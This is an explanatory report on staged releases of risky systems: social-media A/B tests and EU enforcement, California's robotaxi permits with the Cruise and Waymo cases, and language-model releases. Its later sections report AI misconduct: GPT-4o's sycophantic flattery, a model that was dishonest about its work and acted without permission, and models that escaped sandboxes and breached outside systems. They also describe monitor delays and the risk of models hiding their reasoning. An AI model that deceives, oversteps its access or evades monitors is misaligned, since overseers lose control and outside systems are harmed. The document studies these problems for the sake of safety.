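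Effects that appear slowly need longer tests. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, varied the number of advertisements that nearly 35 million Pandora listeners heard over 21 months. The eventual loss of listening was about three times what a one-month test would have shown. LinkedIn sometimes keeps about 5% of users on the old version for a month or more after a release, but Xu and colleagues recommend this only when there is a strong reason to expect a delayed effect.

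The remaining harms are those nobody measures. A feed that makes people lonelier may still increase the time they spend on it, and the harm will then appear as a success in the test. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a chatbot update that had also done well in its test on users.

### What field experiments found about polarisation

Åslund and Lomuscio assumed in their simulated recommender that recommendations push people towards extreme views. Experiments on real feeds do not clearly support this assumption. During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academic researchers to change the feeds of consenting users. In one experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms and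 saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political polarisation did not change measurably.

A companion study removed reshared posts from people's feeds and also found no measurable effect on polarisation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for a randomly chosen part of their 23,377 participants and found the same result.

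These studies are good evidence against large effects within three months. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit misinformation. So the algorithmic feed in the comparison was not the usual one.

A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find an effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 consenting users for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw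 more felt about two points colder.

The two sets of results are compatible, because the X experiment targeted hostile posts directly while a chronological feed changes many things at once. Together they suggest that ranking can shift political feelings slightly, but they don't establish that ordinary feed algorithms have made countries more polarised. All the experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users while politicians and publishers kept writing for the usual algorithm. Like the early stages of a gradual release, they therefore couldn't measure how politicians and publishers would adapt if everyone's feed changed.

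Withdrawing an algorithm may not undo its effects. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found that moving people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one made some of their political opinions more conservative, but moving people the other way had no comparable effect. This is probably because the algorithm had led users to follow new accounts, which they kept following after the switch.

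The X experiment with 1,256 people also shows that platforms could measure some of these effects. Surveying a few thousand users during each major expansion of a rollout would cost little compared with the rest of the test.

### The Digital Services Act and TikTok Lite

Companies choose their own guardrails, tolerances and exceptions, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) adds legal duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess systemic risks, such as harm to minors, public health and elections, at least once a year and before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessments must consider recommender systems, among other factors.

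This is a weaker check than drug regulation. A platform doesn't need approval before it launches a function, and the law sets no numerical limit on harm and does not define "critical impact". Requiring a full assessment for each of Spotify's 10,000 yearly experiments would be impractical, so some threshold is necessary, but platforms are the first to judge which changes cross it.

The European Commission enforced the duty in 2024, after TikTok released TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The case moved quickly:

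- On 17 April 2024, the Commission asked for the risk assessment and gave TikTok 24 hours to supply it.
- On 22 April, having not received it, the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards programme.
- On 24 April, TikTok suspended the programme in the EU itself.
- On 5 August, the Commission made binding TikTok's commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to replace it with one that would get round the withdrawal.

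The case was unusually easy because TikTok had launched the rewards without submitting an assessment, so the Commission never had to prove that they were addictive. It also helped that the programme was running in only two EU countries when the Commission acted.

Cases about established designs have taken much longer. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and two years later issued preliminary findings on its addictive design, including features such as infinite scrolling. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook. Eunews (2026) reports that 52 members of the European Parliament then asked it to move faster against Meta. A Commission spokesperson replied that a comparable US case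 had taken three years, while the EU had reached its preliminary conclusions in two.

The Commission has also begun to examine ranking more directly. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover the risks of the platform's move to a recommender based on Grok, its AI model. In November it announced preliminary findings about "rabbit holes" on TikTok, in which the feed keeps showing similar and possibly harmful videos (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, the Commission believes TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor introduced effective safeguards. TikTok rejects the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

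According to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' stated preferences and stop using watch time to choose recommendations. That would forbid a signal that many platforms treat as a sign of success, and no company guardrail is likely to do the same. But LinkedIn's replayed ramps took a median of 12 days to reach half of users, and regulators can't investigate that quickly. The law would work better alongside ramps if platforms had to include their guardrails, tolerances and exceptions in their risk assessments. An investigator could then check whether a company had looked for a harm before releasing a change.

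### Whether users should have to consent

Drug trials require informed consent and an ethics committee's approval, but platform users usually accept general terms of service and never learn which tests they are in.

A Facebook experiment became a public controversy in 2014. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that Facebook had reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of some of 689,003 users for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words. The effect was tiny, but Facebook had relied on its data policy for consent. The journal later published an expression of concern that the study may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

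Platforms have a good case for routine testing without individual consent. They can legally release most changes to everyone at once, and a test exposes fewer people to a bad one. If Spotify had released everything it tested, the changes behind its 42% rollback rate would have reached all users. Asking for consent thousands of times a year would be tiresome, and people who agreed might differ from those who didn't. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found that people often object to a randomised comparison even when they would accept either option for everyone without a test, but this objection is a poor reason to prefer an untested release.

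But this defence covers only changes that a platform could reasonably have released to everyone. It doesn't justify making feeds gloomier to see what happens, or testing a possibly addictive reward scheme on teenagers. In such cases the platform should ask for consent and submit the plan to independent review, as drug companies do. The Meta and X experiments on polarisation show that enough users will agree to take part.

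## Driverless cars licensed in stages

Pedestrians can't opt out of sharing a street with a driverless car, so California requires companies to get permission for each stage of a trial. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares.

### The sequence of permits

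| Stage | Agency | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Insurance, trained test drivers and earlier tests under controlled conditions |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, and a safety case |
| Public deployment | DMV | 50,000 miles of driverless testing, and a safety case |
| Free passenger rides (pilot) | CPUC | DMV testing permit and experience on Californian roads |
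| Paid driverless rides | CPUC | DMV deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan |

A safety case is a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. The passenger safety plan covers matters such as how riders identify their car and what happens if someone threatens them.

Few companies in California have moved beyond testing with a safety driver. In October 2026, the California DMV listed 26 companies with permits for that stage. In early November, it listed six that could test without a safety driver and four that could deploy to the public. Tesla was listed only for testing with a safety driver.

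The mileage and safety case requirements are part of rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect in later months. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), heavy trucks may now go through the phases too, but need 500,000 miles in each. Police can report a company for its cars' traffic violations. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of being told to. The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, without suspending its permit.

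The California DMV has also dropped "disengagement" reports, which counted how often the self-driving system was switched off during tests. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included routine and precautionary interventions and gave little insight into safety. Companies now report a takeover only if it follows a system failure that affects driving. This is a better measure of reliability, but it may miss mistakes the system makes confidently, such as misreading a road sign.

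The CPUC's own requirements did not change in April. In September, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) proposed requiring more companies to publish where and when their cars operate, and allowing driverless pilot programs to serve airports. The proposal has no legal force until the commission votes on it, which could happen on 8 October at the earliest. A separate state law, SB 1246, will require local technicians to help with stranded cars and allow fines when a car obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes. It takes effect in July 2028, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026).

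### Limits by place, speed, weather and hour

A company can limit exposure further within each permit. TaxiPoint's *Fully Autonomous Fare Paying Taxis Arrive* describes California's first permit for paid driverless rides, which Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, received in 2022. The permit allowed 30 cars to drive on selected San Francisco streets at up to 30 mph between 10pm and 6am, but not in heavy rain, fog or smoke.

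Some of these limits have a physical basis. A car must be able to stop within the distance at which its sensors can recognise an obstacle. If it travels at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to react and brakes at a rate *a*, its stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

The table assumes a half-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s² on a dry road or 4 m/s² on a wet one.

| Speed | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet |
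|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 20 m | 29 m |
| 45 mph | 39 m | 61 m |
| 65 mph | 75 m | 120 m |

If fog cuts the sensors' useful range to 50 metres on a wet road, the car can't safely exceed about 40 mph, whatever its permit allows. At 30 mph it can stop well within that range. The fleet size and hours in Cruise's permit were also choices, since its cars would meet fewer people at night.

The DMV's current list also includes limits that don't follow from physics. AutoMo may test at any hour in San Francisco at up to 35 mph, but in Sunnyvale it may drive at 45 mph only between 9am and 9pm. Companies propose the conditions they designed their cars for, and those conditions become binding when the DMV approves them. A company must apply again to add an area.

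Zoox, owned by Amazon, also limits who can ride. In November 2026 it started service in Santa Monica with employees and their friends and families, and it plans to open a public waiting list next year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Its cars have no steering wheel, so it needed a federal exemption to charge for rides. The exemption is capped at 2,500 cars a year, according to Popa's *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (2026).

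### Cruise: the crash and the report

On 10 August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire chief had objected that stalled robotaxis were getting in the way of her crews. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and at the DMV's request Cruise halved its fleet to 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

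On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The dragging was a failure of the vehicle. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to correct the software, and estimated in its recall report that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By then its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so the chance of such a crash over that distance was between 5% and 39%. The earlier, smaller stages were very unlikely to reveal the fault.

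Cruise's reporting failures began the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, Cruise showed DMV officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not tell them that it had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the full video at the first meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but had internet problems. Nobody pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise's written reports to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also omitted the dragging.

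On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Baker explains that under CPUC rules, a company's passenger authorisation is suspended automatically when the DMV suspends its permit. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country on 26 October.

The penalties that followed were for Cruise's reporting. The company paid $112,500 in a settlement with the CPUC and $1.5 million under an agreement with NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The next month, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

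Cruise had a software fix within weeks. Restoring trust was harder, because approval at every stage depends on regulators learning about adverse events, and most of the evidence about a crash is on the company's own computers.

### Waymo's growth and safety record

Waymo expanded from San Francisco to Los Angeles in 2024 and to San José in 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a new vehicle, the Ojai, and service in more parts of northern and southern California. By November 2026, Waymo operated in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

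Waymo says its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by July 2026, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that all the companies with testing permits in the state together logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Most of the evidence about driverless cars therefore comes from public service, after the cars have passed the last licensing gate.

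Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, made the most detailed crash comparison in 2025, using 56.7 million driverless miles. They compared the crashes Waymo must report to NHTSA with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault. They adjusted the human figures for crashes not reported to the police and for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

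This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people on city streets, even allowing for possible bias from the researchers' employer. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police reports and also found large reductions. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per mile fell.

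Waymo's record doesn't yet show whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Americans suffer roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including two in 2025 in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. With no fatal crashes in 270 million miles, the rule of three would put the upper bound on Waymo's rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, but even two raise it to 2.3, which is above the national rate.

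The 2025 comparison also excluded freeways. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways only in November of that year, and freeway driving has since caused some of the company's most serious trouble with regulators.

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | About 3,000 |
| 2026 | Driving into standing water | More than 3,000 |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | Nearly 3,900 |
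| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 |

Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company resumed them in July, after the June recall, and expanded its service in California in August. Then three cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways.

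According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said the new incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The freeway ban will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states but said it would continue testing there with specialists behind the wheel, which returns its freeway driving to an earlier stage.

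No one was hurt in the construction-zone incidents near Burlingame, and Waymo's cars didn't hit anything, so a count of crashes would have missed the problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in late November Waymo was still working on a remedy for the freeway fault, and that NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating a January collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

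### One update, every car

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the November recalls covered Waymo's whole fleet. Such a recall is usually a software update, so a company can correct every car quickly, which is an advantage over human drivers. But an update can spread a new fault just as quickly, because it moves every car to the new policy even though the fleet stays the same size.

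Suppose each of 4,488 cars drives 150 miles a day, and an update introduces a fault that injures someone once every million miles. If the whole fleet gets the update at once, the first injury comes after about a day and a half on average. If only 45 cars get it, the average wait is about five months, which gives engineers more time to notice other signs of trouble.

But by the rule of three, ruling out that injury rate takes about 3 million miles without an injury. The full fleet would cover that distance in four or five days, but 45 cars would need well over a year. No company can wait that long for each release, so developers have to rely heavily on simulation and on replaying recorded drives.

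The school-bus recall shows how such checks can fail. Waymo said it had updated all affected cars by November 2025. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA found that most of the violations happened after that, and in November 2026 the agency began examining whether the update was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations for school-bus violations since March.

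Cars with the same software can also fail together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Hundreds of cars stopping at once can block buses and ambulances across a city. A pilot with 30 cars would not have shown this, however many miles they drove.

### Do the gates test safety?

Critics can point out that the process relies heavily on the companies' own statements. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, one requirement for a DMV deployment permit is that the manufacturer is satisfied with its own test results. Under the new rules, companies must describe their safety case and explain how the evidence supports it, but they need not submit all the evidence. The DMV's reason is that the evidence can be highly technical and voluminous.

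The mileage requirement is also a weak test. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash every 250,000 miles. An equally safe system would complete 50,000 miles without an injury crash 82% of the time, and a system five times as dangerous would do so 37% of the time. The requirement mainly ensures that a company has some experience on the road.

The CPUC's check is narrower still. When Waymo applied to expand in 2026, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the San Francisco power cut. CPUC staff ruled this was not a valid ground for protest, because the DMV is responsible for road safety and their own task was to check the passenger safety plan. But they did ask Waymo how it would protect riders and the public during major disruptions.

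However, the DMV must itself be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk before it issues a deployment permit. It can demand information about incidents and now receives more data on how the cars perform. It has said that no single safety standard for automated driving exists, so a fixed technical test would be hard to write. The freeway ban shows that the DMV will act on dangerous driving before anyone is hurt.

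The entry gates therefore seem to test mostly preparation and documents, while the DMV's later powers let it respond to how the cars drive. To strengthen the gates, Los Angeles's transport department has proposed that companies attest to a further 30 days of road experience before they carry passengers on a new type of road, such as a freeway. Baker proposes rejecting this for companies that already operate. Thirty days might not have helped with Waymo, whose cars had carried passengers on freeways for about six months before the first pause. A requirement to show that the cars can handle closed lanes, like the one Waymo must now meet to return, would have been more useful.

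### What delay costs

R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* calls the state's permitting notoriously slow. CPUC staff took six weeks to approve Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles in 2024, but six and a half months to approve another expansion in 2026. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, such delays may lead to more deaths.

Delaying a single expansion leads to few additional deaths. Suppose a delay of six and a half months kept 1,000 cars off the road, and each would have driven 150 miles a day in place of a human driver. The cars would have replaced about 30 million miles of human driving. If they prevented 80% of the deaths human drivers would have caused over those miles, they would have saved about 0.3 lives.

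Delaying the whole technology could lead to far more deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars could take over a tenth of all driving with the same 80% reduction, delaying them by a year would result in about 3,200 more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the research organisation RAND simulated several futures and found that allowing the cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers usually saves more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Their argument depends on regulators being able to tell when the cars have become safer, but deaths are so rare per mile that regulators would need data from a large fleet.

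A crash or a cover-up can delay a company longer than a permit review can. Sixteen months after the CPUC allowed Cruise to operate throughout San Francisco, the company's robotaxi business had ended.

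## Language models released in stages

The companies that build large language models have mostly set their own release stages, whereas California decides when a driverless car may carry passengers. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. Each released version stays fixed until the next update, but updates can draw on users' feedback. A chatbot that keeps receiving such updates is therefore a learning system, and hundreds of millions of people can be exposed to it.

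### GPT-2 in four sizes

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company withheld the full model because people might use it maliciously, and released a much smaller one as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers considered this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. In May, OpenAI followed the decision with a plan for "staged release", in which it would release larger versions one at a time.

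| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. The score comes from a survey by researchers at Cornell University and reflects how believable people found the text.

OpenAI wanted time between releases to weigh the risks and benefits, and it worked with outside partners who studied possible misuse. In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan. Watching for such events is a looser condition for release than requiring a model to pass a test.

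When OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse but said it could not be aware of all threats. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could make GPT-2 produce propaganda by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on their own texts. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but it considered this too inaccurate to use alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, and one text in a hundred came from the model, only about 16% of the flagged texts would be machine-written.

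OpenAI became more inclined to release the full model because its text scored only slightly higher for credibility than that of the version already available. This reasoning limits the increase at each step but not the total. Five more steps of the same size would add almost a full point to the credibility score, though each new model would look harmless compared with the one before.

At each stage, OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 to everyone, whereas a drug trial gives the same drug to more people. Researchers could therefore only extrapolate from evidence about one version to the next. The plan gave them nine months to study the weaker versions, but it could not keep the capability scarce for long, because other developers had released larger models before the full GPT-2 came out in November 2019.

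### The GPT-4o update that users liked

By 2025, OpenAI ran its main models on its own servers, so it could replace a faulty version. It had to do so that April after updating GPT‑4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

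OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the update |
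| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought its behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and overruled the testers. There was a case for this, because the testers had not identified sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. Few updates would be released if a vague doubt could always block them. But OpenAI could have limited the update to a small share of users while it developed a test to measure the testers' concerns.

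The A/B test was also a poor check on this update. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to judge the updated model. A model trained to win approval will tend to pass a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice is good. OpenAI believes that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

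The release to all users began on 24 April and finished the next day. Over the following two days, monitoring and user feedback made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The previous version served as a baseline policy. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people to the update, but with the same measurements, the update would probably still have passed every stage.

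OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned an extra phase in which volunteers try some updates before launch. This process is better because OpenAI can now stop an update for a fault that users enjoy.

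### Who got the 2026 models first

Developers became more cautious about access as models improved at finding and exploiting security flaws. In spring 2026, Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, OpenAI limited the model in June to a small group of trusted partners. This time the US government was involved. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". An executive order had asked certain AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for review. Altman reportedly said that the next step depended on the limited release going well, a condition that is hard for outsiders to check because it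 doesn't specify which harms count or what rate is tolerable. OpenAI later opened the model more widely.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users, with its strongest cyber functions withheld. It did so under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, after concluding that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Before giving more of its own staff access, OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as people intend and remains responsive to human oversight.

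The withheld functions reached some customers nine weeks later. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to selected members of a programme for authorised security work. All approved members were to receive it in the following weeks. OpenAI already rates the model as dangerous, so this stage depends more on vetting customers than on testing the model. The vetting is meant to keep the model from people who would misuse it.

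A clean record among vetted partners is weak evidence that a public release would be safe. Suppose one customer in 1,000 would use a model for an attack. A random group of 30 would have only about a 3% chance of including such a customer, and vetting should lower that chance. Ten million customers would include about 10,000 of them. The partners can find faults in the model, but they can't show how often the public would abuse it, because OpenAI chose partners who seemed unlikely to do so.

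Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September. Two days earlier, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

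OpenAI had promised this kind of check before release after the GPT-4o update. Faults of behaviour blocked the launch, and the previous model provided a standard for comparison. OpenAI kept the underlying base model for further training. TechRadar's *OpenAI just launched GPT-6.2* reports that on 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying subscribers and business customers, but not to free accounts. It is less clear what evidence supported this release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mentions stronger safeguards and better results on professional work, but better professional work is not evidence that the model has become more honest.

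### Harm before release

A staged release limits how many people can use a model, but not what the model can reach during training and testing before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their isolated sandbox and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected them to stay in the sandbox.

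Training alone can involve a great deal of exposure, which a company would miss if it counted only customers. Suppose a model attempts a million tasks during a training run, and one attempt in 100,000 ends with it reaching an outside system. The expected number of such incidents is ten, and the chance of avoiding them all is about one in 22,000.

OpenAI first paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to study model behavior and test its safeguards. Anthropic, which had disclosed incidents of its own, announced on 31 August that it had paused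 its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

After a first round of fixes at OpenAI, a model in training still gained limited internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. It used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments, and they found flaws in almost every service that still had limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after repairs and improvements to monitoring and shutdown systems. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

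OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The company says its tests found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit. The tests are also limited because they use current models to search for flaws, and the next training run may produce a model that is better at finding them.

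Monitoring is meant to catch what containment misses. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags suspicious activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after the system flags it, which is a long time for software. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

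### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier safety check. It calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, these would become full safety cases like those driverless-car companies have to prepare. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development.

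The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the main technical proposals:

- *Alignment:* Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that exploit the test environment. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks a run.
- *Containment:* Developers should keep attacking their own sandboxes with versions of the model saved during training, and repair the gaps.
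- *Monitoring:* Live monitoring should detect misaligned actions, alert staff and pause a run before it causes harm. Records of what agents did should be impossible to alter.

Automatic graders should not see the model's chain of thought, its written step-by-step reasoning. If training penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave it out while behaving the same way, and monitors would lose a useful warning.

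Several senior people would review each safety case, including research leaders, the head of safety and the chief scientist. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that each reviewer would have a veto and that a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Those responsible for a run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

Several vetoes protect better than one, but the benefit is smaller when reviewers share blind spots. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal gap, at least one would spot it 88% of the time. Reviewers who read the same document and work for the same company are likely to miss the same things, so their combined chance is probably lower. In California, by contrast, the DMV can suspend a company's permit against its wishes. OpenAI has said it intends to involve outside organisations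 as its framework develops, and an outside veto would strengthen the proposal more than another internal one.

The harder problem is what evidence a safety case can contain. A learner cannot discover through safe trials alone which untried action is disastrous, so someone has to supply knowledge from outside those trials. For a training run, this might be proof that a machine has no physical connection to the internet, or results from smaller runs. Proof of isolation is much stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the new model behaves. Using smaller runs requires extrapolating, as OpenAI did between sizes of GPT-2, and OpenAI concedes that new complexity emerges at each level of capability. It therefore treats matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as a distant goal.

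Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case also holds only "in a given context". A case that rests on isolation from the internet no longer holds once employees connect the model to their files. OpenAI's September guidelines covered only reinforcement-learning runs, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external use. During research, when OpenAI trusts the model least, it depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Alignment and controls built into the product matter more once the model needs access to real systems. An alignment fault that did no harm in the sandbox can therefore become dangerous after the model passes a review and moves to wider use.

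### Privileged access and defenders without tools

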